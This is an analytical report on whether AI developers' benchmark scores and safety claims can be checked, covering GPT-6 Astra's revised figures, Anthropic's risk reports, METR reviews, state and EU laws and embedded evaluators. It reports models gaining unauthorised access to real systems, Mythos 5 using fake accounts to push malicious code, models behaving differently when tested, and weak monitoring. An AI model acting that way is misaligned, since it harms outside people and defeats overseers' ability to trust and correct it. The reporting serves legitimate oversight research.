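Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond are about right, and the test is easy to rerun, but this doesn't show that the scores are right because the test is easy to rerun. In the model of misreporting, exaggeration does fall towards zero when a figure is verifiable and many capable people can check it. But the scores would also be accurate if developers would never invent a score, or if they saw little to gain from an extra point or two on one test among many.

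The Chinese study could compare cities with more and less civic engagement. Epoch AI's table has no such comparison group, because it contains no scores that outsiders would have struggled to check. The cases of Llama 4 and o3 can't serve as one, even though their large discrepancies involved an unreleased version of a model and a mostly secret test. People remember these cases because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the hard-to-check scores that later turned out to be accurate.

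An independent tester could properly test whether expecting a check makes developers' scores more accurate. Before the next round of launches, it could pick half of a list of public benchmarks at random, announce that it will rerun those, and quietly rerun the other half too. If developers' scores exceeded the tester's by more on the unannounced half, the expectation of a check would likely explain the difference. The tester would need many models, because a single comparison on a test the size of GPQA Diamond can miss a gap of several points.

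Without that experiment, the best available clue is the pattern across the different kinds of choice. Developers' scores hold up well on a test that leaves little room for discretion, but run higher than outsiders' across a broader set of benchmarks. This pattern would appear if easy checking discouraged developers from making up scores but left them free to choose flattering methods, which are harder to challenge. It would fit equally well with developers being honest throughout and knowing how to get the best results from their own models.

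For the threat of a rerun to deter inaccurate scores, a correction must also harm the developer. IQuest's score fell by about five points, and OpenAI had to explain itself. Both outcomes seem minor compared with the value of a successful launch, and a developer can expect most of the publicity before anyone carefully reruns the test. Deterrence would then depend on customers and investors remembering the last correction when the next model comes out, which none of these studies measured.

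## How reliable are the claims that only the developer can check?

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed several of its figures over the next day. One was the model's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up. The rate was 4.2% in the first archived copy of the post, 2% three hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The figure came from an internal OpenAI test, so nobody outside the company could run the test to check which number was right.

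### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

Forlini traced the revisions by comparing archived copies of the post.

| Model and test | First version | Later on 3 September | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
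| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

Some of the changes made Astra look better. Its reported rate of making things up was about a third of that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the first version and about a fifth in the second. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was also lowered by nearly ten points, which widened Astra's lead because Astra's score stayed at 97.6%.

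Other changes made Astra look worse by comparison. Doubling Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, reduced Astra's improvement over the older model. On HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, OpenAI raised Fable 5.1's score from 56.6% to 58.1% and that of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. These changes suggest that OpenAI wasn't revising scores only to make Astra look good.

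OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the post to give its best estimates. OpenAI was considering putting Sol's ExploitBench score back to 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, since developers are often still adjusting the model and the test in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what had changed in a test whenever they revised a score.

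Readers need to know how many items the test contained to judge whether chance could explain the hallucination figures. With about 100 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card gave hardly any detail about this test and left out the number of items.

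Both models' rates fell by between two and three points, then returned to exactly their old values. This looks more like a switch between two versions of the test, or two ways of scoring it, than like chance. If so, Astra's rate was about twice as high under one as under the other, and OpenAI's general remarks about noise do not explain why it changed its mind.

The FrontierMath revisions show that figures from non-private tests can also be unstable, but Epoch AI holds the problems and can run them itself. Readers also had an outside result for ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, and ARC Prize's own test had produced 99.9%. For the hallucination rate, readers had only the archive, which could show that OpenAI had changed the number but not which number was correct.

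### A rating that rests on judgement

Developers publish hallucination rates, which come from tests, but also conclusions about how dangerous their models are, for which no single test exists. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those with unintended aims) in high-stakes settings as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company's previous rating was "very low".

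Anthropic bases its case in the report on several claims. It thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. It expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. It thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both hidden and present in every situation, and it expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the remaining harm.

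The safeguards contribute less to the low rating than that outline suggests. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have severe hidden misalignment in every situation. The rating therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely.

Anthropic gives four arguments for that, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the models in question, and its tests of those models' behaviour. Individually, the arguments support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

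Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before any evidence, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments bring them to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%. If a shared flaw makes the four worth no more than one, the odds are 1 to 8, or about 11%. These numbers are invented; Anthropic's report uses words instead of numbers. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could create such a flaw, because it would make both the earlier models' records and the latest tests look better. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

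Outsiders cannot rerun any of this. To check it, they would have to read the company's internal evidence and decide whether "very unlikely" is a fair description.

### Why METR agreed with a case it found weak

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to check some of these claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They saw unpublished material but did not inspect the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

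Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The withheld material included examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these examples, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Still, the public version gave readers a more favourable impression than the full one, which misreporting by selection would also do.

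A reader can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. Suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that the risk is low, and a behaviour test then comes back clean. That would happen 95% of the time if the risk were low, but also 80% of the time if the risk were high, because the model would hide its faults. The result should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91%.

Next, testers ask the model to carry out the steps of a serious attack, and it fails. Suppose it would fail 90% of the time if the risk were low and 10% of the time if the risk were high. A reader who again starts out 90% sure that the risk is low should now be nearly 99% sure. This result is much stronger evidence of low risk than the first one.

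How long a low rating lasts also depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it is weak, a stronger model needs a new argument. Weakness is also getting harder to demonstrate. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated research and development (R&D) but was less confident in it than before, because models had reached the top of its best tests.

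METR had been in the same position earlier in the year. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. In its review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

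METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's risk report based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after Opus 4.6's release changed its mind, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic then proposed changes to the risk report. METR considered them in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and still found the risk report's evidence inadequate.

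METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It compared the public text with five passages that Anthropic had left out, and judged that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly.

### What an outside evaluation can rest on

A third-party evaluation may contain little independent testing. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model and its reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own.

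Experts can often spot an implausible pattern in 212 scores, so it helps to have them review the results. But if the scores were too high, METR's assessment would probably be wrong in the same direction. The NBS had this problem when it calculated GDP from firms' returns that local officials had dictated.

METR was able to disagree more specifically when it had more access. In the autumn of 2026, it used a private version of Anthropic's risk report and a large amount of other internal data to study how far AI was speeding up AI research at the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A reviewer with only the public report would have found it hard to argue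 that the models might have crossed the threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

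A reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should only have to trust an evaluator's honesty. She wants evaluators to publish enough of their evidence for other scientists to form their own views, partly so that people can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that capacity limits and companies' trade secrets make full openness impossible.

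Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI developers. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it does not approve whatever Anthropic shows it, but they don't show whether a reviewer with no such ties would have been harsher. Most of the key evidence is redacted, so nobody else can repeat the review to find out.

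### How much goes unchecked

*The novelty exposed* found a third-party evaluation in 8 of 40 reports on open-weight models, but its bar was low. The report on Mistral 7B passed because it mentioned an independent evaluation by human judges. The real share may be lower, because the study could sample only models with a linked paper, and 80 of the 171 model designs in the software library it used had none. However, language models read and classified the reports, and no human has yet checked their work.

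That count covers what developers chose to include at release. Outsiders may have tested the same models later, which is easy when anyone can download them. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were rarely the only source of results on safety benchmarks, but the results they collected can show little about a test that only its owner can run.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published at release with 183 evaluations from after release. Developers wrote little about subjects such as bias and environmental impact, and less as time went on. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But when developers didn't disclose where training data came from or what the training infrastructure consisted of, outsiders could not fill the gap, because only the developers had that information.

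Better reporting would help with some of this. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. It would not have applied to Astra's hallucination test, but it is meant to fill the same kind of gap in reporting. With such details, a reader could work out whether a change from 4.2% to 2% might be chance, but would still have to take the developer's word for both numbers.

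The broadest safety claims are hard to check mainly because they are vague, not because details are missing. Cotra argues that what companies say about the danger of losing control of AI is too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An inspector with access could disprove a false claim like "Our monitoring system caught 95 of 100 planted attempts to steal data", but would find it much harder to refute "Catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated", even with every document in the company. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about the risks than try to confirm such statements.

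In the model of misreporting, secrecy and vagueness both make a claim less verifiable. More access can counter secrecy but not vagueness, so a developer can admit evaluators and still publish conclusions too vague for them to contradict.

### When outside review changed a safety claim

There are few clear examples of outside review leading a developer to correct a safety claim. The best one concerns the number of times Claude models had broken into other people's computers. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

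In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

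Anthropic itself found the fourth incident, because it was preparing for METR's review. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement in Chinese cities to similar anticipation, but among officials who would otherwise have exaggerated. Anthropic's first count seems to have been an honest mistake caused by a quick search. The case suggests that expecting a review can improve accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive.

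METR's reviews have also led to changes in Anthropic's reports, though it is harder to say how important the changes were. According to METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the two organisations exchanged drafts and evidence, then both revised their documents several times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. It expected a similar update after pointing out the miscounted survey answer. The main conclusion did not change in any of the three cases.

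Outside testers can also uncover behaviour that a developer then has to explain. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

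AISI published these findings in August, and both organisations released investigations in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they agreed Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved, which would be good news, or because the models were aware of being evaluated, which would not. So outside testing established what Mythos 5 had done, but not whether Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

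Anthropic may also have withdrawn a claim under criticism. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats an account by the critic Nathan Calvin. He says the company wrote to Congress blaming hacking incidents on a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show what prompted the change.

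Some errors last a long time without anyone outside correcting them. One of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous uses, had a gap in its coverage that the company did not notice for eleven months. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, it also retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. This correction depended on the company finding the fault and choosing to publish it.

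All these corrections come from Anthropic, but that is not evidence that its claims are less accurate than other developers'. It has repeatedly given METR internal material to review, which creates more chances to find mistakes. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR published the study as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Like the Chinese provinces' confessions, these corrections don't show how common errors are elsewhere.

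## Do current rules and agreements bring scrutiny or only disclosure?

Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while preparing records that it had chosen to show METR. A company with no such arrangement might have missed the fourth and reported only three. Laws and contracts can make such checking depend less on a developer's goodwill, but they differ in what a developer must publish, who can check it, who has a reason to check it, and what the consequences are for a false statement.

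### Two state laws about catastrophes

California adopted SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, post a report with each new model, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

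New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, a developer need not report on a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

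A system card can serve as the required report. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe how far third-party evaluators were involved. The developer can redact trade secrets and security information, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

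Neither law requires an outside evaluation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law included third-party audits, which the final version dropped. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested its model.

The laws also don't cover most of the claims that customers see, because those claims aren't about catastrophic risk. Examples include inflated coding scores and the hallucination rate that OpenAI changed twice in two days.

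Some of the most important documents never reach the public. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, lawmakers dropped a requirement that companies publish assessments of models they use internally. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. The bill exempts both the summaries and incident reports from the state's public records law. New York will also keep incident reports confidential, but from 2028 its new oversight office must publish anonymised totals each year.

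Confidentiality may prevent misuse, but it keeps outside researchers from checking the reports, so any scrutiny has to come from a few state officials.

### What a false statement costs in California and New York

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

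By Becker's reasoning, if a developer had a 10% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $100,000 to it. A developer could be fined for several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. Even so, the fines alone are unlikely to deter a false claim that helps sell a successful model.

Lawmakers had considered a stronger deterrent. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted a developer's false or misleading statements if these were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

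This exemption protects developers that make honest mistakes, which may encourage them to admit errors. But it makes vague safety claims harder to challenge. A prosecutor would struggle to prove both that a claim of "low risk" was false and that no reasonable company could have believed it.

Both states can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This gives outsiders something definite to check, but it gives the developer a reason to promise little and word its promises vaguely.

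### Protecting the people who already know

An employee may know that a safety claim is false without special access. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 protects whistleblowers who tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw a monitoring system fail could therefore report it with some protection from retaliation.

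The Assembly's analysis notes that lawmakers removed contractors, who may do much of a company's testing, from the whistleblower protections. Embedded assessors are not the developer's employees either, so those protections probably don't cover them. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

### Europe's regulator can test the model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives officials more power to check developers' claims. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect in August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

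All developers of these models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, though open models are exempt from some duties other than the summary. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

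The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model. It can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface, or to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying false or misleading information. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matched that of the first half, 3% of its turnover for the year would be nearly $1 billion.

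A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models promise to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of those models and to use independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

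| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Risk framework and model report | Risk framework and model report | Summary of training data |
| Main confidential documents | Internal-use risk assessments, incident reports | Internal-use risk assessments, incident reports | Technical documentation, incident reports |
| Specific power to test models | None | None | Yes |
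| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Whistleblowers | Some employees | None | Employees and contractors, under a separate EU directive |

The EU approach resembles China's use of survey teams, because officials can check a claim without help from the public. But the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months. How much scrutiny those powers bring will depend on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff and is willing to act against large companies.

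### Deception was already illegal

Regulators can also use older laws. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false advertising. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

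Unlike a benchmark tester or an invited evaluator, the FTC can compel evidence, including internal messages in which employees discussed a claim before publishing it. Its authority isn't limited to catastrophic risk, so it could also investigate an exaggerated test score.

In 2025 the FTC took action against a smaller company, Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. Workado had to notify customers and stop making claims it could not support, but it paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though a company that breaks a resulting order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

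The subpoenas do not show that either developer deceived anyone. Such investigations are mostly private and slow, so they can lead to penalties for a false claim long after customers have relied on it. But Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, which would be more serious than a $1 million fine.

### Why it matters who chooses the checker

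When the law leaves checking to private evaluators, their independence matters. The clearest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Each year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

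Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, much as Chinese growth figures clustered just above their targets.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met a limit when it didn't. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so reporting improved not only because the new system attracted more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn about violations.

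The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed to the improvement. Paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little if nobody had repeated their measurements. An AI evaluator that refuses a developer's money removes one source of pressure, but the developer may still choose the evaluator and decide whether to invite it back.

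### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, desks and internal tools, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can see how the company trains a model and whether its safeguards work, which they could not do with only the finished model.

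METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged communications and the design of Anthropic's models, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic may share design information when it is important for assessing risk, but someone at the company must approve it. Anthropic has told employees to speak to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

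METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR can tell readers what access it received. In an arrangement with less access, an evaluator may also publish its opinion on whether a redaction was justified. 春夏冬 describes METR's publication rights as equivalent to those in that arrangement.

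These terms are clearly better than earlier ones. For its pilot study of several developers in early 2026, METR needed each company's approval before publishing non-public information about it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, but Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

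Redaction can still remove much of what readers need, as it did in METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than the one in its October announcement.

METR has less of a financial conflict of interest than the Gujarat auditors had. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better in the long run, but neither exists yet. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but some accounting firms that were also large enough missed frauds at companies that paid them.

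Gyges objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a critical report, it would look as if it had something to hide. That gives METR some protection, but only while customers, investors or politicians care about how it looks.

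### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that the company would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

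Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests.

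Published terms allow a closer comparison of three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, with listed exceptions | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
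| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within agreed categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | The access it received | How redactions affect its conclusions | Requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

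Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and workspace.

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. This restriction is serious because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its testers, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not.

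If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research that a monitoring system missed something, Apollo cannot publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over testimony that may be hard to confirm any other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

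These agreements bring scrutiny, because skilled outsiders will examine evidence that the public cannot see. But each developer chose its own evaluators, and no one is due to repeat their work as the engineers did in Gujarat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. She also said that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, or parameters, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI releases for its leading models.

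### Will published documents attract checkers?

Supporters of mandatory disclosure can argue that a published document gives outsiders something to check a company's conduct against. In February 2026, Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The group compared the release with OpenAI's published framework, which it said required extra safeguards for a model with such strong cybersecurity skills. It needed no access to the company's systems to do this.

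OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. So disclosure attracted scrutiny, but the published promise was vague enough to give the company a defence.

Disclosure can also put pressure on developers that avoid outside testing. Once every large developer must describe how much outsiders were involved, customers can see which companies involved no outsiders. This resembles Grossman's unlabelled boxes, except that the law requires the seller to disclose. The disclosure requirement will encourage outside testing only if customers or investors care about the answer, and a brief, friendly evaluation may satisfy them as much as a demanding one.

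The opposing view is that without access and serious penalties, developers will mainly produce documents. The model of misreporting supports this view where claims are hard to disprove, and a reader of a system card cannot tell whether a test of an unreleased model took place as described. Cotra adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether powerful models might try to escape human control, so even an auditor with full access may lack an accepted standard.

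The evidence so far supports this view for judgements about risk. METR needed unpublished material to see that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The case for disclosure is stronger for specific promises about conduct, because outsiders can sometimes check whether a company kept them.

Officials could get developers to make more claims that are specific enough to check. New York's oversight office can require developers to report or publish more than the RAISE Act lists. It could ask for the number of items in each safety test, the settings and the complete results, including failures. New York will also charge large developers a fee to fund the office, but the developers will not choose who supervises them. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

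## Where does the comparison between cities and AI developers break down?

Wang and colleagues suggest that their finding may apply wherever organisations make verifiable claims directly to the public, and they propose studying company disclosures next. AI developers are an obvious candidate, but they share only some of the features of Chinese local government that the study relied on.

| Part of the Chinese study | Cities | AI developers | Is there a counterpart? |
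|---|---|---|---|
| Independent yardstick | Satellite images | Outside tests | Fully, but only for downloadable models |
| Units | 292 cities | Roughly a dozen leading developers | No |
| Preferred direction | High GDP, low pollution | High ability, low risk | Yes, with complications |
| Audience | Many residents with partial evidence | A few experts, plus rivals and customers | For claims about ability, but hardly for safety |
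| Superiors | A party that promotes and dismisses | Boards, investors, customers and regulators | Only in pieces |
| Stability | Measuring a city's light does not change it | Models can recognise a test | No |

### A satellite needs no permission

Satellites record the light from every city, and mayors cannot prevent it. Wang and colleagues could therefore calculate their ratio even for cities that had not yet joined WeChat and cities whose figures no resident ever questioned.

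Only downloadable AI models are this exposed. For other models, outsiders depend on the access that the developer sells or permits. Apollo Research says that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, so readers may learn little about the tests.

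The resulting record has many gaps. SPAR's comparison covers 447 models and 291 benchmarks, or about 130,000 possible combinations. Only 194 of these (about 0.15%) had both a developer's score and a comparable independent one. Many of the missing combinations would be pointless to test, but the study of Chinese cities had a satellite reading for almost every figure it needed.

Where outsiders have access, rerunning an evaluation is a better check than satellite data in one respect. It produces another score on the same test, whereas economists have to estimate how much GDP a given amount of light implies. But a tester's choices can change the score enormously. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that suited it, with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points more than it scored in the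 standard harness at maximum effort.

### Too few developers

The Chinese study could detect an effect because it covered 292 cities, whereas Baack and colleagues covered only 11 AI developers. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of independent units, so with 11 cities the standard error of the interaction effect would have been about √(292/11), or 5.2, times as large. The estimate would then have been less than one standard error from zero instead of more than four, which is too close to distinguish from chance.

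Adding more models helps less than it seems to, because releases from the same company share its managers, its incentives and often its testing staff. The 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined are therefore not 139 independent cases.

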